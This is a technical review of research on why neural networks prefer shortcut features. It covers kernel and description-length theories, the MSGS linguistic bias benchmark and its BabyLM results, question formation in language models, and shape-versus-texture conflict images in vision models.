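A very wide network makes predictions much like a weighted vote among its training examples, in which examples more similar to the input count for more. The *neural tangent kernel*, a function that depends on the architecture, measures this similarity. Hermann and colleagues used it to explain why amplifying a feature biased their nonlinear networks but had little effect on linear ones.

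The kernel of a linear network is the dot product of two inputs, while the kernel of a ReLU network also depends nonlinearly on the angle between them. A kernel and a data distribution together determine a set of *eigenfunctions*, the basic patterns that the network adds up to form its predictions. Hermann and colleagues found one eigenfunction for the linear network and two for the ReLU network. They then calculated how much the network's overall pattern of predictions would change if one feature were rescaled slightly, and called this the network's sensitivity to that feature.

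In a ReLU network, the difference in sensitivity between two features has the same sign as

$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2,$$

where *a* is a feature's amplification and *μ* is its class separation, the distance from the midpoint to the centre of either class. The network is therefore more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and separation. If the two are equally predictive, the amplified one always wins.

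Suppose one feature predicts the label 90% of the time and another 60%. In the researchers' datasets, their separations are 1.28 and 0.25, so the weaker feature must be amplified about five times as much as the stronger one before the network becomes more sensitive to it. A small difference in reliability takes much less amplification to override. If the weaker feature predicts the label 85% of the time, its separation is 1.04, and amplifying it 1.24 times as much as the stronger one is enough.

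The calculation relies on several approximations:

- The network has two layers and is extremely wide.
- A quadratic function replaces the exact ReLU kernel.
- The examples of each class lie almost exactly at its centre.

Hermann and colleagues checked the result numerically with the exact kernel and 50 training examples, and found the same pattern. But they used a standard deviation of 0.01, which put the class centres of even the less separated feature ten standard deviations from the midpoint. Either feature alone would therefore predict almost every label correctly. The figures of 1.28 and 0.25 assume a standard deviation of 1, at which the classes overlap, so the factor of five is an extrapolation from a case with almost no overlap.

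The theorem also gives only the direction of the bias. The two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative, and we can infer little from this about how large the bias would be in a real network.

The result for linear networks is not very informative, because the sensitivity measure would be zero for both features however the network weighted them. With one eigenfunction, rescaling a feature can only multiply all the predictions by the same number, and the measure ignores overall scale. A simpler explanation for the experiments is that a linear network, like a linear probe, can undo amplification with smaller weights if it trains for long enough.

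### When most examples share the shortcut

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon analyse linear networks without assuming that examples lie close to their class centres. Their data forms clusters, and most examples belong to clusters in which the shortcut gives the right label. They prove that features associated with larger clusters have larger *eigenvalues*, the numbers that set how quickly a wide network learns each pattern. The network therefore learns the shortcut first.

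They also calculated how much weight each feature has once training is over. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and the network minimises squared error, the size of the weight for cluster *k* is

$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{V + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2},$$

where *π* is the cluster's share of the data, *μ* is its centre and *V* is the average variance within clusters. Take two shortcut clusters with 45% of the data each and two conflicting clusters with 5% each, all with centres at distance 1. If *V* is 0.5, a shortcut cluster gets about five times the weight of a conflicting one. If *V* is 0.01, it gets only 17% more. When examples vary little within each cluster, the network can fit the rare clusters almost as well as the common ones.

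This formula describes the best linear predictor for the data, so any linear model that minimises squared error would rely on the shortcut to the same degree. Hermann and colleagues, by contrast, defined shortcut bias as relying on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does. The two papers therefore explain different effects, and a network could show both at once.

Spectral decoupling, which adds a penalty on the network's outputs, may remove the part of the imbalance that comes from overconfidence, but not the part that comes from unequal clusters. Lim and colleagues prove that with a very strong penalty, a linear network trained with cross-entropy converges to the same boundary as one trained with squared error, and that boundary still favours the larger clusters.

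The researchers tested the idea on photographs with a pre-trained ResNet-18, using the Waterbirds images and a collection of celebrity faces. The labels that the network seemed to be following aligned better with the large eigenvalues than the true labels did. However, the researchers had identified those labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the result is better evidence that the theory fits the network's behaviour than that it can predict it. The theory also has an internal difficulty, because moving a cluster's centre further out makes the network learn its feature faster but can reduce the feature's final weight, in which case learning speed is a poor guide to final influence.

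### What a harder feature has to repay

Marty and colleagues leave aside the details of training and propose that a network ends up with whichever rule gives the shortest total description of the training labels. This total is the bits needed to learn the rule plus the bits needed to encode all the labels using it. A harder feature therefore wins once the number of examples exceeds the extra bits needed to learn it divided by the bits it saves per label. Noise that neither feature can predict adds the same number of bits per label under both rules, so it doesn't affect this threshold.

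The formula can be applied to training data like that of Lovering and colleagues. Suppose that the target always gives the correct label but costs 400 bits more to learn, and that the competing feature is present in half the examples. When it is absent, the label is always 0 and costs nothing. When it is present, the label is usually 1. If a share *r* of all examples contradicts it, then a share 2*r* of the examples that contain it have the label 0. The excess cost per label is

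$$\tfrac{1}{2}H(2r), \qquad H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

| Evidence rate | Excess bits per label | Examples at the crossover | Counterexamples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.361 | 1,100 | 111 |
| 1% | 0.071 | 5,700 | 57 |
| 0.1% | 0.010 | 38,000 | 38 |
| 0% | 0 | never | none |

Without counterexamples, the competing feature predicts every label, so the harder feature never saves enough bits to offset the extra bits it requires, however large the dataset. When there are counterexamples, the number needed falls only by a factor of three between the first row and the third, even though the evidence rate falls by a factor of 100. This is because the competing rule needs more bits to encode each counterexample when counterexamples are rarer, about 10 at a rate of 0.1% and under 4 at a rate of 10%. On this account, the number of counterexamples should therefore matter much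 more than their share, a question that the fine-tuning experiments on evidence thresholds did not settle.

The same reasoning may explain why pre-training helps. A model that has already learned much of the structure behind the target feature has fewer bits left to learn, so the crossover occurs at a smaller dataset size.

More data does not always favour the target feature. Marty and colleagues built a second version of their coloured-digit task to show this. Each image came from one of two equally common environments with opposite colour codes. Red meant a high digit in one and a low digit in the other, so colour alone could not predict the label. Shape gave the correct label 85% of the time. A small watermark identified the environment, but using it required memorising 100 patterns. A network that did so could combine the watermark with colour to predict every label.

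With moderate amounts of data, the networks relied mainly on shape. With more data, they switched to the combination of watermark and colour, which would fail in any environment with new watermarks. In such cases, a network uses the robust feature only within a range of dataset sizes, relying on a crude shortcut below that range and an elaborate one above it.

Marty and colleagues found that predicted and observed switching points matched closely in both versions of the task. The theory does not predict the gradual transitions because it compares only rules that use entirely separate features. The tests also used only small fully connected networks and simple images, because estimating the bits requires training many networks from scratch.

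A deeper limitation is that the theory predicts which rule a network will end up with but does not explain how training finds it, since gradient descent does not explicitly minimize description length. Gradient starvation could be part of the mechanism, because a feature that takes few examples to learn is also likely to reduce the loss first.

### Does more data help?

Dataset size is useful for comparing the accounts because only the compression account includes it explicitly. The kernel calculations assume an unlimited sample from the data distribution.

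Hermann and Lampinen's network, trained on 256 examples, relied on an easy feature with 80% predictivity over a harder one with 90%. Encoding each label takes 0.72 bits given the easy feature and 0.47 bits given the harder one. Over 256 examples, the harder feature would save only about 65 bits, which may well be fewer than the extra bits needed to learn it. This result fits the compression account, and so do those of Paren and of Qiu and colleagues, whose networks adopted the more reliable feature when trained on enough data.

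Shah and colleagues' noisy-coordinate result may still fit the compression account, even though the networks ignored complex coordinates that they had enough data to learn. The simple coordinate was uninformative in 10% of examples, so switching would have saved only 0.1 bits per label, and learning a complex coordinate could take more bits than that saved over the whole dataset. If learning one takes no more than one bit for each example in the original training set, the compression account predicts that the networks would switch by the time the set was ten times larger. Gradient starvation gives less reason to expect a switch, because a network that memorises the exceptions also removes the gradient they provide.

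## Representing a linguistic feature and preferring it

On the compression account, pre-training should make a language model more likely to adopt grammatical features during fine-tuning. Warstadt and colleagues pre-trained models on different amounts of text, then fine-tuned them on the same set of ambiguous tasks, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS). The models could detect grammatical features after fairly little pre-training, but needed far more before they preferred those features to superficial ones. The researchers conclude that a model first learns to represent a feature and only later learns that it matters. However, the same pattern could arise if pre-training kept making grammatical features easier to extract long after models could detect them.

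### Twenty ambiguous tasks

MSGS pairs each of four target linguistic features with each of five competing surface features, giving 20 ambiguous tasks. Nine control tasks train and test a model on one feature at a time.

| Feature | Type | The label is 1 if the sentence... |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology | linguistic | has an irregular past-tense verb, such as "slept" |
| Syntactic category | linguistic | has an adjective |
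| Syntactic construction | linguistic | is like "Sue is eager to sleep", not "Sue is likely to sleep" |
| Syntactic position | linguistic | has its main verb in the "-ing" form |
| Absolute position | surface | begins with "the" |
| Length | surface | has more than a set number of words |
| Lexical content | surface | contains "the" |
| Relative position | surface | has "the" before "a" |
| Orthography | surface | is in title case, with capitals as in a headline |

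In "Sue is eager to sleep", Sue is both the one who is eager and the one who sleeps, which linguists call *control*. "Sue is likely to sleep" looks the same, but "likely" describes the whole event of Sue sleeping.

The next table shows one set of sentences from the task that pairs syntactic position with lexical content.

| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
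| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | yes | yes |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | no | no |
| Inoculation | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase. | yes | no |
| Inoculation | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying the vase. | no | yes |
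| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | yes | no |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | no | yes |

Without inoculation, a model trains only on sentences like the first two, and either feature predicts their labels. Inoculation replaces a few of them with sentences like the next two, labelled according to the main verb. Every sentence in the table contains one "-ing" verb, so a model has to identify the main verb to find the target and can't just look for that ending.

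The test sentences come from different templates, so a model can't succeed by recognising a template it has seen. In these training sentences, the main verb is also the first verb, so a model could use a third rule, based on whether the first verb ends in "-ing". The inoculation sentences fit this rule too. In the new templates, it gives both test sentences the wrong label, as the "the" rule does, so a model's test errors don't prove that it followed the "the" rule.

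Warstadt and colleagues included another set of sentences that can distinguish these cases. These sentences use the test templates, but the two intended features agree, so a model that follows "the" classifies them correctly and a model that follows the first verb misclassifies them. Training also mixes several templates, which makes an accidental rule of this kind less likely to fit all the training data.

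### The linguistic bias score

The researchers score each model with the Matthews correlation between its answers and the target's labels on the disambiguating test set. They call this the *linguistic bias score*. If *a* is the share of label-1 sentences that the model gets right and *b* the share of label-0 sentences, and the test set has equal numbers of each, then

$$\text{LBS} = \frac{a + b - 1}{\sqrt{1 - (a - b)^2}}.$$

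A model that always follows the linguistic feature scores 1, and one that always follows the surface feature scores −1. If the model has the same accuracy *a* on both labels, the score is 2*a* − 1. A score of 0.7 then means 85% of answers match the linguistic feature, and a score of −0.4 means 30% do.

A score of 0 is ambiguous, like a 50% match with each feature in Si and colleagues' tests. A model can score 0 by guessing. It also scores 0, by convention, if it gives every test sentence the same label, because the formula then gives 0/0. Scores can also average 0 when half the runs score near 1 and half near −1. Warstadt and colleagues therefore plotted the full distribution of scores.

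### How much inoculation each model needed

The researchers tested 13 models built on RoBERTa's design. They pretrained twelve themselves, three on each of four amounts of text from Wikipedia and self-published books: 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The thirteenth was the public RoBERTa-base, pretrained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each model at three learning rates on each of the nine controls, and on each of the 20 ambiguous tasks at four inoculation levels (0%, 0.1%, 0.3% and 1%). This took 267 runs per model and 3,471 in total.

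Most models scored almost perfectly on the controls, but those pre-trained on fewer than 100 million words often failed to learn the adjective and control-construction features. The researchers excluded a model from a comparison if it scored below 0.7 on the control for either feature at the same learning rate.

Without inoculation, only RoBERTa-base regularly preferred linguistic features, though it still followed surface features much of the time. The other models mostly followed surface features, but those with more pre-training tended to need fewer counterexamples to switch to linguistic ones.

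| Words of pre-training | Inoculation at which linguistic answers overtake surface ones | Counterexamples among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | the change is incomplete even at 1% | more than 100 |
| 10 million | between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | already under way at 0% | about 0 |

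These ranges combine all 20 tasks, but results varied widely with the surface feature. Most models followed the linguistic feature over sentence length even with no inoculation. They strongly preferred letter case to the linguistic features, and more weakly preferred the presence and order of particular words. When irregular verbs competed with letter case, RoBERTa-base needed only ten counterexamples to adopt the linguistic feature. The 100-million-word and 1-billion-word models needed 100 to do so reliably, and the 1-million-word models never did.

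The two ends of the table are weaker evidence about pre-training data than the middle. The 1-million-word models had 45 million parameters and the others 125 million, so their strong surface preference may partly reflect their size. RoBERTa-base is a single model that another group trained on data that also included news and web text. From 10 million to 1 billion words, where model size and text sources were constant, a hundredfold increase in data moved the switch by one step on the inoculation scale.

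### What the control tasks leave open

Warstadt and colleagues infer from the controls that pre-training contributes to a linguistic preference mainly by teaching models which features matter, and less by teaching them to extract those features. Passing a control task isn't enough to support that inference. A model passes if it detects the feature with roughly 85% accuracy after fine-tuning on thousands of labelled sentences, whether it needed 50 or 5,000 of them to reach that accuracy. A model can therefore pass the controls for two features that aren't equally extractable.

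The choice of features also favours the conclusion that models represent linguistic features early. In early experiments, the researchers tried a larger set of linguistic features and removed several that their models could not detect. One was whether a sentence contained a pair of antonyms, such as "little" and "big", which only RoBERTa-base could learn, even in an unambiguous task. Models therefore represented antonyms late too. The conclusion applies to the features that remained after this selection.

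The compression account lets us estimate how large a difference in extractability would suffice to explain the results. Inoculating sentences contradict the surface feature whether it is present or absent. If they make up a share *r* of the training data, a model that follows the surface feature needs *H*(*r*) extra bits per label, where *H* is the binary entropy. Over 10,000 labels, this is about 114 bits at 0.1% inoculation, 295 bits at 0.3% and 808 bits at 1%. A model should switch to the linguistic feature when this total exceeds the extra bits it needs to learn that feature.

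On this account, the 1-billion-word models need roughly 110 to 300 more bits to learn the linguistic features than the surface features, and the 10-million-word and 100-million-word models need roughly 300 to 800 more. RoBERTa-base would need about the same number of bits for both. This last prediction is more plausible given that RoBERTa learned Lovering and colleagues' grammatical targets in about as few bits as BERT needed for some of the easiest surface cues.

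Measuring how quickly each model learned the nine control tasks could test these predictions, but Warstadt and colleagues did not report this. If a model trained on 10 million words needed only 20 extra bits to learn a linguistic feature but still did not use it after 30 counterexamples, ease of learning would be a poor explanation. It would be much more plausible that the model had not yet learned which features matter. If the gaps were hundreds of bits, ease of learning would explain most of the result.

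The results for sentence length fit the idea that relative extractability predicts which feature a model prefers. *More Room for Language* (2024) fine-tuned models 20 times on each pair of features and found that length was generally the hardest surface feature to detect and morphology the easiest linguistic one. A model that has trouble detecting length should be less likely to rely on it. Letter case may be easy to detect, since capitalising every word changes many of the units the model reads, and a single changed unit could be enough to reveal it. But inferring this from the models' preference for letter case would be circular.

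The two explanations may describe the same change. Lampinen and colleagues found that a network can represent one feature much more prominently than another even after learning both. If pre-training makes the form of the main verb more prominent in a model's activations, a new classifier will probably learn it faster and be more likely to use it. Separating the explanations would require two models that learn both features equally easily but prefer different ones.

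### Forming questions

English question formation is a less artificial test. A network can learn to move the main clause's auxiliary to the front, which is called the hierarchical rule, or to move the first auxiliary, which is called the linear rule. McCoy, Frank and Linzen's small recurrent networks mostly preferred the linear rule. Warstadt and colleagues note that the same group later found that networks prefer the hierarchical rule if their architecture follows a sentence's tree structure, but not if they process the sentence as a sequence. BERT also processes sentences as sequences, but it was trained on billions of words and followed the hierarchical rule in Warstadt and Bowman's experiment.

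Transformers trained on much less text behave more like the small recurrent networks. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews a 2023 experiment in which Yedetore and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM on 9.6 million words of transcribed conversations with children. One test sentence is "Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike". The corresponding question begins with "does" under the hierarchical rule and "doesn't" under the linear rule. The researchers checked which of the two auxiliaries each model assigned a higher probability at the start of the question. The transformer assigned a higher probability to the hierarchical choice in 26% of cases and the LSTM in 15%, both well below the 50% expected from guessing. This measure covers only the first word, so it doesn't show that either model would have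 formed the rest of the question by the linear rule.

Larger training sets help transformers with grammar in general, but the evidence on questions is mixed. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* tested transformers and LSTMs on several constructions that linguists use in arguments about innate grammar, including questions. Both generalised better with more data, and transformers improved faster, but the overall gain was small. Bazin and colleagues report that a transformer scored 65% with 10 million words of mostly spoken language and 69% with 50 million, where guessing would give 50%. On question formation it stayed close to chance throughout.

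ELC-BERT, which won a competition for models with small training sets, did far better on a different test. After training on 10 million words, it chose the grammatical question over an ungrammatical one 88% of the time. It had gone through those words more than 2,000 times, so the size of the training set is an incomplete measure of how much training a model has had. ELC-BERT also learned by filling in missing words using the text on both sides, while the transformers in the *Unified Assessment* predicted each next word from the text before it.

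Removing evidence from the training text can also create ambiguity and reveal a structural preference at a scale where models tested on MSGS mostly show surface preferences. In *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) started with 100 million units of Wikipedia text and rewrote every phrase in which two or more modifiers came before a noun. The resulting text could include "two dogs" and "fluffy dogs", but never "two fluffy dogs". Linguists expect the number to be further from the noun than the adjective because it applies to the whole group of fluffy dogs.

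The models preferred the expected order in 70% to 76% of 150 test items, depending on model size. The smallest model, with 52 million parameters, did best. For phrases like "these two dogs", the figure was between 80% and 94%. People in comparable experiments also prefer this kind of order, but usually most strongly for a different combination, as in "these fluffy dogs". The researchers checked whether the models simply placed words closer to the nouns they most often accompany, but this did not explain the preferences.

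These results don't contradict MSGS. The Wikipedia models had no competing feature that predicted the right answer throughout training, whereas "contains the" predicts every label in a fully ambiguous MSGS task. A structural preference can be strong enough to determine a model's answer when the training text gives no evidence either way, but too weak to override a simple cue that predicts the training labels.

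### MSGS in the BabyLM Challenge

ELC-BERT won the BabyLM Challenge, in which participants train language models on no more words than a child might hear. The limit is 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. For the first challenge, in 2023, the organisers added MSGS as a hidden task that they revealed two weeks before the results deadline. It counted for 20% of the total score.

They kept five control tasks and six ambiguous ones. The ambiguous tasks pair three linguistic features with the presence of "the" or with whether "the" comes before "a". The selection leaves out length, which models seldom prefer, and letter case, which they usually prefer. It also omits inoculation, so it provides less information about models that follow the surface feature.

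*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a headline MSGS score for each leading model and a separate average for the ambiguous tasks. The table's last column gives averages participants obtained by repeating the fine-tuning.

| Model | Pre-training | Headline score | Ambiguous tasks, official | Ambiguous tasks, repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.47 | 0.10 | −0.26 |
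| BootBERT | 100 million words | 0.28 | −0.22 | −0.68 |
| RoBERTa-base | about 30 billion words | 0.24 | −0.37 | |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 2 trillion tokens | 0.26 | −0.24 | |

The headline scores are all positive, even though three of the four models mostly followed surface features, because the headline score averages all the subtasks. These include the controls, where a high score shows only that the model can detect a feature. A model with perfect control scores and no preference between the features would get 5/11, or 0.45, which is about the same as ELC-BERT's 0.47. A model with perfect control scores that always followed the surface feature would get −0.09 instead of −1.

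Repeating the runs changed the results further. Charpentier and Samuel (2023), in *Not all layers are equally as important*, fine-tuned ELC-BERT with three random seeds and three learning rates, and its average on the ambiguous tasks fell to −0.26. Samuel (2023), in *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers*, used five seeds and three learning rates for BootBERT, and got −0.68. The official procedure used the same examples for validation and testing, which Samuel warns can make scores too optimistic. Participants who choose settings by test score are likely to select unusually favourable runs.

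An average score can hide strong preferences in individual runs. When the main verb competed with the presence of "the", ELC-BERT averaged −0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.88. A spread that wide means most runs had a strong preference, some for the verb and others for "the". The same pre-trained model preferred different features depending on the seed and the learning rate.

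Averaging over features also loses information. In the official results, ELC-BERT scored 0.71 and 0.97 on the two tasks about the main verb, and −0.51 and −0.46 on the two about the control construction. Llama 2 had the opposite pattern, with −0.77 and −0.96 for the main verb and 0.93 and 0.23 for the control construction. A general preference for linguistic features would not produce such differences, but they could arise if each model's preferences depend on how easily it extracts each feature, which the challenge did not measure.

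Some of the models in the repeated runs may not have represented the features well enough for a comparison. LTG-BERT, which ELC-BERT is based on, averaged 0.65 on detecting adjectives and 0.50 on detecting whether "the" comes before "a". The original study would have excluded runs with control scores this low.

RoBERTa-base's result is the hardest to reconcile with the original conclusion, because this model had shown a linguistic preference. In the BabyLM tasks where "the" was the competing feature, it still followed the linguistic feature for adjectives and the control construction, scoring 0.36 and 0.46, but it scored −0.95 for the main verb. The original study also found a lot of variation between RoBERTa-base's runs, and it included the length tasks, on which models do well. The official BabyLM figures don't include a measure of variation between runs, so we can't tell from them which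 result is more typical of RoBERTa-base.

Llama 2's score is a reason not to assume that the trend in the original study continues with more data. Warstadt and colleagues suggested that pre-training beyond RoBERTa-base's 30 billion words could make a linguistic preference more consistent. Llama 2 was trained on far more text but mostly followed surface features. It also has a different architecture and predicts only the next word, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data. In Charpentier and Samuel's repeated runs, a RoBERTa model's average score was nearly the same with 10 million words of training text (−0.67) as with 100 million (−0.66). That agrees with the original experiment, in which models trained on these two amounts of text switched in the same range of inoculation.

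The BabyLM organisers used MSGS only once, in 2023. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes a hidden task on world knowledge in its place, and the official 2026 tasks listed in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) do not include MSGS either. Recent discussion of MSGS therefore still relies largely on the 2023 scores. Bazin and colleagues cite them, along with the question-formation results, as evidence that language models systematically generalise by surface rules. This fairly describes most of the averages for models trained on 100 million words or less, but it does not hold for every feature, since even at that scale ELC-BERT sometimes followed the main verb almost perfectly.

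## What shape-versus-texture conflict images measure

MSGS uses training sentences written so that both features predict the labels equally well. The best-known test of feature preference in computer vision lacks this control. Researchers take an image classifier already trained on ordinary photographs, show it pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and record which object it predicts. Early results suggested that image networks strongly prefer texture. Researchers still disagree about whether those results arose because texture is easier to extract, because it predicts the labels of photographs better than shape does, or because of how the test pictures were made.

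### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or rows of bottles. Both sets covered the same 16 classes, including cats, cars, clocks and knives. The researchers combined the two sets using style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture in the style of another. They made five images for every pairing of a shape class with a texture class, or 1,280 in total. They left 80 of these out of the score because the shape and texture came from the same class.

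They tested four convolutional networks, which detect patterns by passing small filters over an image. The networks had learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, which the researchers mapped onto the 16 broader ones, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat". All four networks had classified every source picture correctly. A network's *shape bias* is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}},$$

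where the two counts are the images on which it named the shape's class and the texture's class. Answers that name neither don't count.

Ten people saw the same images briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These networks date from 2012 to 2015, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

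To test whether the training data caused the texture bias, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The new textures were almost useless for identifying the class, but the outlines mostly survived. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. The same architecture can therefore learn either preference, and they concluded that the texture bias came from ImageNet rather than the network's design.

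### How training changes the score

Less drastic changes to training also shift the score. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with random alterations to the photographs. Each row of the table adds one alteration to those above it.

| Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
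|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops that keep at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + more frequent alterations | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

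Standard training crops each photograph at random, sometimes to as little as 8% of its area. A small crop of a cat photograph still shows fur but often lacks the cat's outline, so cropping makes shape a less reliable cue. Noise and blur mainly affect texture, making it both harder to extract and less informative. The same problem arose with blurred backgrounds in the Waterbirds experiments.

Architecture made less difference. A ResNet-50 with every convolution replaced by attention, the core operation in transformers, had a shape bias of 20%, compared with 23% for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained the same way.

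Networks that mostly gave texture answers still represented shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith froze the networks and trained linear probes to read the shape class and the texture class of the conflict images. At AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the probes identified shape 77.9% of the time and texture 65.6%. At the corresponding point in ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Guessing would give 6.25%. Shape became harder to read in the remaining layers before the output. As with sentence structure in BERT, information about shape was available but had little influence on the networks' answers.

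### Easier to extract, or more reliable?

Conflict images can't show why a network prefers texture, because nobody controlled how well each cue predicted the labels during training. Suppose texture identifies the class in 95% of ImageNet photographs and shape does so in 80%. A network may then prefer texture because it predicts the label better. If the percentages were reversed, the same preference would be good evidence that texture is easier to extract. The shape bias measured on conflict images could be 20% in either case.

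Geirhos and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about how predictive the two cues are. They tested BagNets, which classify an image from small patches without considering how the patches are arranged. With patches 33 pixels wide, a BagNet had the correct ImageNet class among its top five guesses 86.4% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. With 9-pixel patches the figure was still 70.0%, so small details predict most of the labels. The ResNet-50 trained and tested on repainted photographs, where such details were of little use, scored 79.0%. These results fit the idea that local cues are more predictive on ImageNet, but they don't establish it, because a patch can contain part of an outline and repainting can damage outlines as well as textures.

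ImageNet's labels also make texture useful. They include many dog breeds with similar shapes, and Hermann, Chen and Kornblith suggest that a network has to use texture to distinguish them. The conflict test requires only the broader class "dog", for which shape might be enough. A network can therefore carry over to the test a preference for texture that it needed to tell breeds apart.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith compared how easily networks learn the two cues by training new networks directly on conflict images, with either the shape or the texture as the label, and varying the amount of training data. This comes close to measuring extractability by the number of examples a learner needs. The cleanest comparison used Navon figures, large letters made up of many copies of a smaller letter. The large letter is the shape and the small one is the texture, so the two cues differ only in scale.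 AlexNet and ResNet-50 both learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it from fewer examples and in less time. A BagNet with 17-pixel patches learned the small letter more easily. An untrained standard network therefore has no general difficulty learning shape, at least for letters, which makes it more likely that ImageNet is the source of the texture bias.

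Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, avoided the problem of unknown predictivity by controlling the training data. Their images showed simple figures that varied in colour, shape, size and orientation. There were three classes, and in training all four cues always indicated the same class. The team then tested the networks on every combination of cue values. A network that used only colour would always output the class indicated by colour, which would match the class indicated by any other cue a third of the time.

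The researchers trained a fully connected network, a small ResNet and a vision transformer, each from ten random starting points. All three strongly preferred colour. The ResNet's preference was the weakest, and it also used size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour from the cues, the networks relied on size. In a similar experiment on photographs of faces, networks preferred ethnicity to gender and gender to age. None of these three cues fully accounted for the networks' accuracy on the faces, so the networks probably also used a cue that the researchers had not labelled.

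Every cue was equally predictive, so these preferences must come from the learner and from how the cues appear in the images. Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preferences to each cue's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest possible description. They argue that far more settings of a network's weights correspond to simple cues than to complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple cue. Their estimates of complexity correlated well with the networks' preferences.

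Texture was not among their cues, and other experiments with equally predictive cues gave conflicting results for it. Shape was easier to decode than texture from Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks, and the trained networks favoured shape. In Park and colleagues' experiments, networks relied much more on an added texture than on the object in the photograph. Neither cue is easier to extract in general, so the result depends on which shapes and textures the researchers use.

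### Problems with the pictures

Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the object's shape appears only once. This difference in area matters for the same reason that networks relied more on a circle's colour when the circle was enlarged. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) tested the effect of area in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* by gradually fading the background of the conflict images to white.

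They also changed the task to resemble experiments with children. Each trial had three images: an anchor, one with the same shape and one with the same texture. The researchers compared the network's internal activations for the three and counted a shape decision if the shape match was more similar to the anchor than the texture match was. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 made shape decisions in only 2% of trials with the original background and in slightly more than half with a white background. Vision transformers reached 70% to 80%, and a ResNet-50 trained without labels came close to 100%. The researchers also tested the networks trained with labels using ordinary classification and found a very similar pattern.

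Similarity between activations is an imperfect measure of what a network has learned, because untrained ResNet-50s also showed a fairly strong shape bias. They may have been responding to overlapping pixels. When Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions so that matching shapes no longer overlapped, all the models still chose shape more than half the time, though the margins varied more. The shape bias was weaker with entirely new shapes and textures, but it was stronger in trained networks than in untrained ones.

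Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) make four further criticisms in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. One is that the shape and texture cues are not fully separate. A texture made of many clocks still contains round outlines, so a network that answers "clock" may be responding to shape. Across classes, networks' accuracy on the supposed texture cue was correlated with their accuracy on pictures that contained only shape. Their accuracy on the supposed shape cue was related mainly to their accuracy on edge drawings, and not to their accuracy on silhouettes.

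The shapes in conflict images are also easier to recognise than the textures. When 22 people tried to name both, they got 78% of the shapes right and 42% of the textures. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one of Geirhos and colleagues' control experiments, people told to ignore shape named the correct texture only 14.2% of the time, as Hermann, Chen and Kornblith calculated from the data. The human shape bias of 95.9% therefore partly reflects people's failure to recognise the textures.

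Another criticism is that the test restricts a network's answers to 16 classes. If a network's top guess is "rabbit", which is not one of the 16, and its second is "cat", the test records "cat". The convolutional networks that Kim and colleagues tested named the correct shape in 20% of images and the correct texture in 30% when limited to the 16 classes, but only 4% and 21% when free to choose any ImageNet class. ResNet-50's shape bias, however, differed only slightly, at 22% with the restricted labels and 19% with the full set.

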